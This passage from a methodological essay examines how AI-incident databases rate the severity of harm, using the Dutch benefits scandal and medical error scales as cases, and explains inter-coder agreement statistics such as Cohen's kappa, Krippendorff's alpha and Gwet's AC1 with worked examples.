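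The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has since expanded the scale to 13 categories, adding psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which is roughly damage to what people know and believe. CSET's first taxonomy included psychological harm, which coders found in 18 of 100 incidents, but its second taxonomy left it out. The distress of the student at Kenwood High School therefore had no obvious place on the ten-category scale, but it fits on the longer one. Because one abusive deepfake can now appear under content, psychological harm and child abuse, adding up the categories can count the same incident more than once.

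### The Dutch benefits scandal, coded by hand

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test, because the main facts are not in dispute. The tax authority's risk model treated a second nationality as a sign of likely fraud, and thousands of wrongly accused families lost their payments. A coder who had only the main facts and the criteria above might rate the scandal like this:

| Category | Level | What the coder has to guess |
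|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | 3 or 4 | The total amount |
| Human and civil rights | 2 or 3 | Whether these were "severe restrictions" or "major violations" |
| Differential treatment | 2 or 3 | Whether the discrimination was "systemic" or "institutionalised" |
| Democratic norms | 1 or higher | Whether a government's resignation shows damage or accountability |
| Physical harm | 1 | Whether anyone's health suffered without a mention in the sources |

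If 5,000 families lost $10,000 each, the total loss would be $50 million, which is level 3. If they lost $30,000 each, it would be $150 million, which is level 4. The other categories reach level 3 at most, so the scandal's highest score depends on the total loss, which the coder would have to look up or estimate.

The ratings for rights and discrimination would remain unsettled even with more facts, because the levels overlap. Both plausible levels for rights refer to effects on "thousands", and discrimination by a tax office that builds nationality into its risk model is arguably both systemic and institutionalised. A codebook could settle such cases with a rule or an example, but the published table has neither.

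Foster care is hard to rate for a different reason. MIT's ratings separate direct from indirect harm. The accusations led to debts, and other authorities then made decisions about the children, which suggests the harm was indirect. A coder who regards the removal of children as the central injustice of the affair may not accept that classification.

The rights criteria work even worse when there is only one victim. At Kenwood, armed police handcuffed one teenager. Level 2 requires restrictions that affect thousands of people, so the coder must either rate the harm as negligible or ignore that requirement.

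### Harm scales in medicine

Hospitals grade the harm from their own mistakes, usually with better information than a news article offers. For medication errors, many use an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, an American body. The version from NCC MERP (2022) has nine categories:

- A: circumstances that could cause an error
- B: an error that did not reach the patient
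- C: an error that reached the patient without causing harm
- D: an error after which staff had to monitor the patient, or step in to prevent harm
- E: temporary harm that required treatment
- F: temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or lengthened one
- G: permanent harm
- H: an error after which staff had to keep the patient alive, for example by resuscitation
- I: death

Many of these categories depend on events that staff record anyway, such as an admission or a resuscitation, so raters rarely have to judge directly how bad the harm was. The order of the categories is still debatable, because a patient who recovers fully after resuscitation is rated H, which is more severe than the G given to a patient with a permanent disability.

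Forrey and colleagues (2007), in *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*, tested the index on 101 users of an error-reporting system, who each classified 27 written cases. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61. Randomly chosen participants had a decision chart, on paper or on a computer, but it made no difference. When the researchers merged the nine categories into six, kappa rose to 0.74. Merging categories leaves raters fewer ways to disagree, but it also loses the distinctions between those categories, so the higher kappa does not by itself show that the shorter scale is better.

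Raters have agreed less on the harm scale of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Williams and colleagues (2015), in *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales*, surveyed managers responsible for quality, risk and safety. Kappa was 0.51 for the old version of the scale and 0.47 for the new one, or 0.58 among the more experienced raters. In three of the nine cases, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same score, whichever version they used. Raters struggled to tell "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm" on the old version, and confused moderate harm with mild or severe harm on the new one.

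Agreement was worse among nurses. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) found relatively poor agreement among nurses who used AHRQ's definitions. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals rated nine cases on a seven-level scale adapted from the NCC MERP index, and kappa was only 0.21. In a case about a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm, 66 chose severe harm and 103 chose the top level, which Lee and colleagues had defined by the patient's death. The effect of a mislabelled specimen depends on what happens next, and the nurses seem to have imagined different outcomes.

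These kappas are not strictly comparable, because the cases, the raters and the number of levels differ. Still, all these raters worked in health care, and within each study they read the same short cases. People who code AI incidents are unlikely to agree much better, because their sources are often longer and less consistent, and they must also rate harms that medical charts do not record, such as discrimination.

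### When "negligible" includes "nothing reported"

On the MIT scale, level 1 also covers incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. A 1 for financial harm can therefore mean that nobody lost money, that somebody lost a little, or that journalists never asked about losses. In the data that Giudici and colleagues downloaded in June 2026, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm. A reader cannot tell from the ratings how many of these involved a small loss.

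The ten scores of 5 in the same column also look odd, because under the survey criteria each would mean a loss of at least $100 billion. Either the tracker uses lower thresholds than the survey did, or the model has overrated some incidents.

The broad bottom level can also distort trends. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports that toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. Suppose that in one year 20 of 100 incidents are deepfakes, all rated level 3 for content harm, and the other 80 are rated "negligible" because they have nothing to do with content. If 60 of 100 incidents in a later year are deepfakes, again all at level 3, the "negligible" share falls from 80% to 40%. The category looks more severe only because deepfakes make up more of the incidents. This effect may explain some or all of the reported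 trend.

The NCC MERP index avoids some of this by using separate letters for errors that never reached the patient and errors that reached the patient but did no harm. An AI scale could similarly use separate codes for "no harm of this type", "small harm" and "not stated in the sources". This would add little work, since the coder or model already has to assess each type of harm.

### Coding the worst plausible outcome

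A reasonable argument for the worst-case rule that Li and colleagues applied to unclear incidents is that whether a faulty car hits someone at a red light is partly luck, and an engineer has the same fault to repair either way. But the worst plausible outcome is a death in all three versions of the red light example, even the one at the empty junction. A table built on that rule would show how dangerous the faults are, and readers could easily mistake it for a table of what happened to people.

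The rule also affects which harms are recorded. Li and colleagues recorded at most two harms per incident, keeping the most severe if there were more. They judged severity by who was harmed and by the magnitude of *possible* harm, so a severe harm that was only speculative can displace a smaller one that occurred. Minor harms that tend to accompany more severe ones will look rarer than they are, even among the incidents in the database.

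Medical researchers have used a more restrained version. For *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists rated mistakes in prescriptions for intravenous feeding as if each had reached the patient. They knew the child's age, weight and recent laboratory results, but not the actual outcome. The researchers assumed only that one fact, did so for every case, and called the result *potential* severity. AI incident coders could likewise record actual and potential severity in separate columns. The column for actual severity would have many blanks, which would accurately show how often the sources lack that information.

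### Many small harms and one grave harm

Any scale for whole incidents has to combine the harms to different people, and the MIT criteria do so differently from column to column. Financial losses are added together, so an incident in which a thousand people lose $5,000 each is a level 3. Injuries are not added in this way, so ten thousand broken arms remain at level 2, while a single death is a level 3. For privacy, the level depends mainly on how many people are affected, so a breach that exposes the addresses of two million customers ranks above one that reveals the medical history of 500 patients.

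People disagree about whether any number of small harms can outweigh one grave harm, and each of these columns implies an answer. None of the answers is absurd, but an analyst who compares levels across columns applies different moral rules without saying so.

The choice of what counts as one record makes this worse. The Dutch scandal reaches level 3 or 4 for financial loss when it is coded as a single record. If each family had its own record, almost all the records would be at level 1 or 2, although the total loss would be the same. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that harms that build up over very many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation, do not register at all.

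Hoffmann and Frase's plan to record severity and spread separately is a better basis. A coder would note how badly the typical victim was harmed and how many victims there were. Readers could then combine the two using weights they find defensible, and see whether different weights change the ranking of harms.

### Averaging the levels

The levels of these scales are in order, but the distances between them have no fixed size, and averaging them treats those distances as fixed. Three incidents at level 2 for financial loss have an average of 2 and a total loss of at most $3 million. Three incidents at levels 1, 1 and 4 also have an average of 2, but their total loss is at least $100 million. One could defend the average for money as a rough measure of orders of magnitude, since each of the middle bands is a hundred times the one below. That defence doesn't work for the uneven physical levels,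 or for the step from "systemic" to "institutionalised" discrimination. Using weighted kappa, an agreement statistic for ordered scales, also requires a decision about how far apart the levels are.

Giudici and colleagues set out to analyse the MIT ratings without making that assumption. They looked at ten categories of harm and three sets of ratings: direct, indirect and *inferred*, the last for harm that the model deduced from the incident information. They began with a score called AIH. For each level, they plot the share of incidents at or below it against the level's rank, and measure the area under the curve. The ratings in the data run from 0 to 5, which makes six ranks. If straight lines join the points, the area simplifies to

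AIH = (average rating + 0.5) ÷ 6

So the score is the ordinary average in different units. The published values fit this. Nearly every incident has a 1 for direct environmental harm, which should give 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25, and the paper reports 0.2499. Direct malicious content has the highest direct score, 0.3588, which corresponds to an average rating of about 1.65. The inferred score is higher than the direct one in nine of the ten categories and equal in the tenth, as one would expect if allowing inference raises ratings.

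Their main analysis does avoid using the numbers assigned to the levels. It uses the *Lorenz curve*, which economists draw to show how unequally people share income, and the *Gini index*, which summarises that inequality. A *Lorenz zonoid* extends the curve to several quantities at once. Giudici and colleagues replace people with levels 1 to 5, and income with the number of incidents at each level, using separate columns for direct, indirect and inferred ratings. A high index means the incidents are concentrated in a few levels.

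One can check by hand what the top of the ranking means. Suppose every incident has a 1 in all three columns. The method first divides each count by the average of its column, so level 1 becomes (5, 5, 5) and each of the other four levels becomes (0, 0, 0). The distance between level 1 and any other level is √(5² + 5² + 5²), or about 8.66. There are eight such distances if one counts each pair in both directions, and all the others are zero. The index divides their sum by 2 × 3 columns × 5² levels:

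8 × 8.66 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.462

Environmental harm ranks first in the paper, with a score of 0.4612. That is almost exactly the score a harm would get if it were rated "negligible" in every incident, and the tracker's page reports only one incident with direct environmental damage above that level. A harm rated catastrophic in every incident would get the same score, because the index ignores which level the incidents are in. The method therefore discards the order of the levels as well as the distances between them.

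This also explains why the two rankings in the paper are nearly the reverse of each other. Malicious content has the highest direct AIH and the lowest concentration, and the reverse is true of environmental harm. Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration alone does not indicate greater severity or prevalence, but they suggest it may help identify categories to examine more closely. However, the categories with the highest concentration are mostly harms that the reports hardly ever mention.

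Simpler summaries use only the order of the levels and assume no distances between them. The median is one such summary, but it is of little use here because more than three-quarters of incidents are rated 1 even for financial harm. The share of incidents at or above each level is more informative. If one type of harm has a larger share than another at every level, its ratings are more severe under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. If it has a larger share at level 2 or above but a smaller share at level 4 or above, the ranking depends on how much worse a 4 is than a 2, and the analyst has to give a figure for that and justify it.

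## How is agreement calculated, and why does it fall for rare harms?

Before anyone compares the severity of different harms, they need to know whether a second coder would have given the same incidents the same severity levels. In the simplest case, two coders independently mark each of 100 incidents as severe or not severe. Suppose they agree that 45 are severe and 45 are not. They disagree on the other ten, with each coder marking five of them as severe. The four cells of the two-by-two table for this *balanced example* are 45, 5, 5 and 45.

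*Percent agreement* is the share of incidents with matching codes:

agreement = incidents with matching codes ÷ all incidents = 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90

Some of these matches would occur even if neither coder had read the records, much as students get some answers right in a multiple-choice exam by guessing. That comparison comes from de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for such matches. For each category, one multiplies the share of incidents that the first coder put there by the share that the second coder put there. The sum of these products is the expected agreement, and

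kappa = (agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Each coder called half of the incidents severe, so the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.80, which means the coders achieved 80% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The same formula works for any number of unordered categories, such as types of harm. But nobody observes how often the coders would have agreed by chance, without reading the incident reports. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that the expected agreement follows from an assumed model of how they would have chosen. Other statistics use other models, and for rare harms the results can be very different.

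### Severity levels

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. *Quadratic weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. The usual weights appear in *PrivDev* (2026), a study of how to label the personal data that software handles:

weight = 1 − (difference in levels ÷ largest possible difference)²

On a five-level scale, a match has a weight of 1, and differences of one, two, three and four levels have weights of 0.94, 0.75, 0.44 and 0. One then calculates kappa from the weighted agreement. The following formula gives the same result and is easier to follow:

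quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ expected squared difference)

The expected squared difference is the average squared difference over all pairs of one rating from the first coder and one from the second, even when the two ratings are for different incidents.

Squaring the differences makes one disagreement of three levels count as much as nine disagreements of one level. Suppose two coders match on 99 of 100 incidents, but one rates the last incident 1 and the other rates it 4. Another two coders match on 91 incidents and differ by one level on the other nine. The squared differences add up to 9 for both pairs, or 0.09 per incident. If the expected squared difference is 2, both pairs have a weighted kappa of 1 − 0.09 ÷ 2 = 0.955.

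On MIT's scale for physical harm, level 1 means minor injuries and level 4 means at least a hundred deaths. If one coder assigns a 1 and another a 4, one of them has probably misread something, while nine disagreements between neighbouring levels suggest a vague codebook. These problems need different remedies, but squared weights count them equally, so the agreement figure does not distinguish them. Squared weights also assume that the levels are evenly spaced, which they are not on the MIT scale. Some researchers instead use linear weights, which count a three-level disagreement only three times as much as a one-level disagreement. A team should choose its weights before it sees the codes.

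Weighted kappa can also be high when coders never agree exactly. Suppose one coder uses levels 1 to 4 equally often, and the other always chooses the next level up. The squared difference is 1 for every incident, and the expected squared difference is 3.5, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.71. Yet a study reporting the share of incidents at level 4 or above would get 25% from the first coder and 50% from the second. Studies should therefore report exact agreement, which is zero in this example, alongside weighted kappa.

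### More coders and missing codes

Cohen's kappa needs two coders who both code every incident. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows any number of coders and permits gaps:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average distance between codes that different coders gave the same incident. The expected disagreement is the average distance between two codes drawn at random from all coders' codes. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For ordered levels, it can be the squared difference, and alpha is then usually close to quadratic weighted kappa. In the balanced example, alpha is 0.80, the same as kappa.

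Teams must record skipped questions as missing. If a coder skipped the question about psychological harm and the team enters "no", it records a judgement that the coder never made. Menzner and Leidner warn against this because their simple formulas assume that every coder has answered every question.

### Incidents with several harms

The OECD's language model gave the false gun alert at Kenwood High School two harm codes, psychological harm and a violation of rights. Suppose a second coder chose a violation of rights and physical harm. The two coders agree in part, and the *Jaccard index* measures how much their sets of codes overlap:

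Jaccard index = codes that both coders chose ÷ codes that at least one coder chose

The coders share one code out of three, so the index is 0.33. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used this index for a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems because the taxonomy's open-ended tags did not fit a statistic for fixed categories. A stricter version, MASI, multiplies the index by two-thirds if one coder's set contains the other's, and by one-third if the sets overlap but neither contains the other. Kenwood is the second case, so its MASI is 0.11.

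Neither index corrects for chance. If almost every record in a sample involves a violation of rights, two coders will both apply that code even if they read carelessly. One solution is to use 1 minus the Jaccard index as the distance in Krippendorff's alpha. Teams also need a rule for incidents in which neither coder finds harm, because the index is then zero divided by zero.

One could instead treat every category as a separate yes-or-no question. MIT's longer harm taxonomy has 13 categories, and the two imaginary Kenwood coders would match on 11 of them, or 85%. Most of these matches would be on harms that neither coder considered for long, such as environmental damage. Menzner and Leidner compare this to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Viewers may argue about which it is, but they all agree that it is not a horse, so adding more animals to the list raises their agreement.

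In their worked example, three people labelled four sentences from news articles with 31 types of bias and matched on 91% of the yes-or-no decisions. Leaving out the 20 types that none of them had used lowered the figure to 76%. Empty categories belong in the calculation if the coders checked each one, as an aircraft engineer checks every item on a list of defects. If the coders noted only the harms that stood out, an empty category doesn't show that they looked for that harm and found none.

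An average over categories can also be good even when agreement on a rare harm is very poor. In the version of the statistic that pools all coders' answers, each category has a weight of 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" answers. A harm that coders find in 40% of incidents therefore counts about twelve times as much as one they find in 2%.

### When few incidents are severe

A sample in which half the incidents are severe is unrealistic. Coders using CSET's first taxonomy put at most seven of 100 incidents at the two highest levels. Suppose two new coders each call seven of 100 incidents severe, but only two incidents are on both lists. The cells in this *rare example* are 2 (both coders say severe), 5 and 5 (only one does), and 88 (neither does). The coders still agree on 90% of incidents.

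Each coder now uses "severe" for 7% of incidents and "not severe" for 93%. Expected agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. In the balanced example, kappa was 0.80 with the same number of disagreements.

*Gwet's AC1*, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. Gwet assumes that coders are sure about some incidents and toss a coin for the others. Only the coin tosses can produce agreement by chance, and they do so half the time. Nobody knows how many incidents the coders were unsure about, so Gwet estimates the share from how evenly they used the two codes. If p is the average share of "severe" codes, the result is

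expected agreement for AC1 = 2 × p × (1 − p)

In the rare example, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.13, which makes AC1 about 0.89. With more than two categories, chance agreement is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the categories, divided by one less than the number of categories. AC2, a weighted version for ordered levels, can use the same quadratic weights as kappa.

De Vet and colleagues recommend a simpler measure, which gives separate figures for the two answers:

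agreement on severe = 2 × both severe ÷ (2 × both severe + disagreements)

In the rare-harm example, agreement on "severe" is 4 ÷ 14 = 0.29. If one coder calls an incident severe, there is a 29% chance that the other does too. The same calculation for "not severe" gives 176 ÷ 186 = 0.95.

The last column of the table adds two coders who also call seven incidents severe each, but never the same one.

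| | Balanced: 45, 5, 5, 45 | Rare: 2, 5, 5, 88 | No shared severe incident: 0, 7, 7, 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on "severe" | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Agreement on "not severe" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

### Is the low kappa misleading?

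In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called it a paradox that kappa can be low when coders agree on nearly everything. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives all 14 the same score and the other gives that score to 13, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 13 ÷ 14. If both raters give every item the same score, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

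Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher when coders use a category at different rates. Suppose all ten disagreements in the rare example go the same way, so that one coder calls 12 incidents severe and the other only two. Kappa rises from 0.23 to 0.26, even though the coders now differ systematically. Alpha stays at 0.24 because it pools the codes of both coders.

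*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) describes the main responses to this problem. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed an adjusted kappa, which for two categories is 2 × agreement − 1. It therefore adds no information to percent agreement, and it equals 0.80 in both the balanced and the rare example. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin also wanted researchers to report how unbalanced the categories are and how much the coders differ in using them. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which squares the number of matching codes in each category, adds the squares, and divides by the sum of the products of the coders' totals for each category. It is 0.81 in the balanced example and 0.89 in the rare one. It is still 0.85 for the coders who never rated the same incident as severe.

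Supporters of AC1 reasonably object that kappa treats agreement on easy incidents as largely expected by chance. Two coders who read that a lawyer filed a brief with invented citations don't guess that nobody died. Gwet argues that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, but under kappa it is 0.87 in the rare example. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared both measures on diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed in 88 to 100% of cases, with kappas of 0.57, 0.60, 0.74 and 1.00 and AC1 values of 0.76, 0.84, 0.82 and 1.00. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 or a similar measure whenever one outcome accounts for more than 60% of cases. Most specific harms in an incident database would meet that condition.

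Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's formula for expected agreement, 2 × p × (1 − p), gives the rate at which two unrelated coders would *disagree*. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as a harm becomes rarer, even though agreement is then easier to reach. Two coders who each picked seven incidents at random would have an expected AC1 of about 0.85. The coders in the last column of the table have an AC1 of 0.84, although they had no severe incidents in common. A high AC1 for a rare harm therefore seems to be little evidence that coders can identify severe incidents.

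Kappa avoids this problem. As the number of incidents that both coders call "not severe" grows, kappa approaches the agreement on "severe". If the rare example had 900 more incidents that both coders called "not severe", percent agreement would rise to 99% and AC1 to 0.99. Kappa would rise only from 0.23 to 0.28, and agreement on "severe" would remain 0.29. For a rare harm, then, kappa mainly reflects whether the coders call the same incidents severe.

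Still, the coders in the rare example may be just as skilled as those in the balanced one. Suppose that each coder independently miscodes 5.3% of incidents, whether or not they are severe. By the formulas that Menzner and Leidner give for such errors, the coders produce the balanced example, with a kappa of 0.80, if half of the incidents are truly severe. If about 2% are, the same coders produce the rare example, with a kappa of 0.23.

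What changes is the usefulness of their codes. In the rare example, about two of the 100 incidents are truly severe, and each coder calls seven severe. About five of those seven are false alarms. A regulator who asked the coders for a list of severe incidents would get two lists with only two entries in common, even though both coders would report the same total, 7%. (Real coders can also share errors, which makes them agree on a wrong code.)

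De Vet and colleagues make a related distinction between *agreement* and *reliability*. A scale with an error of half a kilogram is good enough for comparing the weights of adults, who differ by tens of kilograms, but not those of newborn babies. The size of the error is an absolute measure, like percent agreement, whereas kappa is relative because it compares the error with the differences in the sample. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) cites a similar reply to Gwet by Kraemer and colleagues, who noted that it is hard for any measure to reach high reliability when the subjects are much alike.

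De Vet and colleagues conclude that doctors should not use kappa to judge how far they can trust a diagnosis. That seems right for a doctor with one patient, but most research on AI incidents tries to separate severe incidents from the rest and then compare them, for example by type of system. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, found that under certain conditions kappa indicates how much coding errors weaken the measured association between two characteristics. If coders can't reliably identify severe incidents, a real link between severity and, say, self-driving software will look weaker than it is.

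So the low kappa is misleading as a grade for the coders but a correct warning about a list of severe incidents. Since the two readings need different figures, the best practice is to publish all four cells. Readers can calculate any of these statistics from them. For other kinds of variables, a team might report the following:

| What coders record | Main statistic | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as whether anyone died | Cohen's kappa | All four cells, and agreement on "yes" and on "no" |
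| One unordered category, such as the main harm | Kappa for two coders, alpha for more coders or missing codes | Agreement for each category |
| An ordered level, such as severity | Quadratic weighted kappa, or alpha with squared differences | Exact agreement, and how often each coder used each level |
| Several categories per incident | Alpha with the Jaccard distance | Average Jaccard index, and agreement for each category |
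| An amount, such as the number of deaths | Alpha with a distance for numbers | Typical size of the differences |

A study can report AC1 beside kappa. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used two language models to label research papers, does this except in one part of its sample, where every paper had the same label by design. Kappa was undefined there, so the study reported only agreement and AC1. The team should still name its main statistic in the protocol, because someone who calculates both after coding a rare harm will be tempted to put the higher value, the AC1 of 0.89, in the abstract.

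### How many incidents need two coders?

An agreement statistic from a sample of incidents is an estimate. *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*, a set of online statistics notes, gives a simple formula for its standard error:

standard error of kappa = √(agreement × (1 − agreement) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where n is the number of incidents that both coders coded. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. To get an interval of plus or minus 0.1, one therefore needs

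n = (1.96 ÷ 0.1)² × agreement × (1 − agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)²

In the balanced example, this is 384 × 0.09 ÷ 0.5², or about 140 incidents. In the rare example, it is 384 × 0.09 ÷ 0.13², or about 2,040 using the unrounded value for expected agreement. That is more than the AI Incident Database held in autumn 2026, when its newest incident number was around 1,700.

The simple formula overestimates the number of incidents needed for the rare example, because it treats the expected agreement as fixed when it is estimated from the same codes. A fuller formula by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt gives about 1,050 incidents for the rare example and still gives 140 for the balanced one. Even so, two people would have to code more than half the database to measure their agreement on a single yes-or-no question this precisely. If they coded only 100 incidents, the fuller formula would give an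 interval of about −0.09 to 0.56 around the kappa of 0.23. Because that interval includes zero, the coders could be agreeing no more often than expected by chance.

A team that double-codes an entire database knows exactly how often its coders agreed on those records, but it still needs the confidence interval to estimate how well the same codebook would work on next year's incidents.

Agreement on a rare harm is hard to measure because only a few incidents provide information about it. In the rare example, at least one coder chose "severe" for just 12 incidents, and the other 88 provide little evidence of whether the coders recognise severe harm. Jiao and colleagues calculated agreement on a random 150 of their 1,331 incidents. Financial or material harm to the child is the main individual harm in nine of the 1,331, so a random 150 would contain about one such incident on average. One incident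 is too few for any statistic to show whether coders recognise that harm consistently.

Smaller target sample sizes sometimes come from Cicchetti and Fleiss's *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*. Their simulations indicate that weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on how many levels the scale has. That is the minimum for using the statistic and its standard error validly, and it does not guarantee a narrow confidence interval.

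Agreement measured on very small samples is also imprecise. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers coded ten incidents to compare language models with people. Changing the code of one incident moves exact agreement by ten percentage points, according to the update, and weighted kappa can move further. The sample size for harm severity is listed as 100 because each incident was rated in ten categories. But those ten ratings depend on the same reading of the same articles. If a reviewer misunderstands an incident, several of its ratings may be wrong together, so 100 ratings of ten incidents contain less information than one rating each of 100 incidents.

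A *bootstrap* can take this into account. The analyst draws incidents at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and recalculates the statistic. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All ratings of an incident have to stay together in each draw, or the interval will be too narrow.

### Choosing more of the severe incidents

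Coders can learn more from the same amount of work if the sample contains extra incidents that are likely to be severe. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a university teaching page, advises people planning a reliability study to balance positive and negative cases. This makes kappa easier to estimate, but that estimate applies to the balanced sample. For example, the coders with the 5.3% error rate can have a kappa of 0.80 in such a sample and 0.23 in the database.

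Estimating agreement for the whole database requires weighting the incidents. Suppose a search for words such as "died" or "hospital" divides a database of 1,000 incidents into 100 that are likely to be severe and 900 others. The team double-codes all of the likely severe incidents and a random 100 of the others.

| | Both severe | Only first coder | Only second coder | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
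| Likely severe: 100 of 100 coded | 20 | 14 | 14 | 52 |
| Others: 100 of 900 coded | 0 | 4 | 4 | 92 |
| Simple total | 20 | 18 | 18 | 144 |
| Weighted total for 1,000 incidents | 20 | 50 | 50 | 880 |

Each coded incident in the second group represents nine in the database, so the analyst multiplies that group's cells by nine before adding them to the first group's. The weighted total has the same proportions as the rare example, so kappa is 0.23 and agreement on "severe" is 0.29. Without the weights, kappa would be 0.42 and agreement on "severe" would be 0.53. Both figures would be far too high, because the keyword search over-represents incidents where severe harm is obvious.

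The weights also make single incidents matter more. Each incident in the second group counts as nine, so if both coders had called one of them severe, instead of neither, agreement on "severe" would have risen from 0.29 to 0.37. The small sample from the second group therefore leaves considerable uncertainty, and the bootstrap has to draw from each group separately to reflect it, as in *Whose Safety?*.

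The search that forms the groups must not use the codes whose reliability the team wants to measure. It can use an earlier rating by a language model, provided that the coders don't see it. The coders also should not know which group an incident came from, since a coder who expects severe cases will probably find more of them. MIT also chose its ten incidents by group, with one from each of seven risk domains and three more from the most common domains. Without weights, agreement on those ten does not estimate agreement for the whole database.

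### Where the labels and cut-offs come from

Many studies describe kappa values in words. The usual labels come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, which used two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis as an example. Values below zero are "poor", those up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". They did not derive these limits from a calculation or from a study of what happens when researchers use codes of a given quality. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the limits were arbitrary but considered them useful.

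The labels work badly for some of the examples above. The coder who always chooses one level higher than a colleague would have "substantial" agreement on weighted kappa. The coders who never picked the same severe incident would have "almost perfect" agreement on AC1. Vach and Gerke reject applying the labels to AC1, because Landis and Koch wrote them for kappa and AC1 is usually higher, often by a lot.

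Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. Researchers may draw firm conclusions from a variable if alpha is above 0.80, and only tentative ones if it is between 0.67 and 0.80. The cut-offs began as a working rule in a study Krippendorff co-wrote on violence on American television in the 1960s, and spread through his textbook on content analysis. Jiao and colleagues applied these cut-offs when they called all their findings about the causes of incidents provisional.

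These cut-offs give researchers a rule for how they may use the codes, but an alpha of 0.80 means only that coders disagree one-fifth as often as they would by chance. That allows ten disagreements per 100 incidents when half of all incidents are severe, but fewer than three when 7% are. The stricter limit is appropriate for a study that lists severe incidents by name. It may be needlessly strict for a study that only sets aside the obviously harmless incidents, since the coders in the rare example already agree well on those.

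A team can also check whether the disagreements affect its conclusion. In the rare example, 2% of incidents count as severe if both coders must call them severe, and 12% if one is enough. Despite the kappa of 0.23, the team can show that fewer than a fifth of recorded incidents are severe, but the codes are not good enough to show that the share has risen from 4% to 8% since the previous year.

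## How well have human and machine coders of AI incidents agreed?

Two CSET annotators independently code each incident using the second version of the centre's harm taxonomy. Colleagues then review their answers, and CSET checks a random selection before publication.

### Type and cause of harm

CSET's taxonomy splits one large judgement into smaller ones, partly to reduce differences between annotators. Annotators first answer eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects, whether anyone had deployed or sold it, and whether the incident was a test under controlled conditions. They then record whether each element of CSET's definition of AI harm is present, and only then choose a level of harm. If two annotators choose different levels, a reviewer can trace the difference back to an earlier answer.

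According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the questions about the setting reduced these differences but did not remove them. Many fields allow the answer "maybe", so annotators don't have to guess, but this also gives them another way to disagree. If one annotator answers "yes" and another "maybe", an analyst has to decide whether to count that as a full disagreement, half of one, or a missing answer.

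The AI Incident Database describes this process without an agreement statistic, but it appears to store the data needed to calculate one. Each annotator has a separate set of fields, and the third annotator's page, *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, has the same definitions as the first annotator's. Krippendorff's alpha would suit the data because at least three people shared the work, with two assigned to each incident. An analyst would first have to check that the stored answers predate the review by colleagues. If they do, the 214 incidents CSET had covered by 2024 would be enough for a fairly precise figure on any field where "yes" and "no" are both common.

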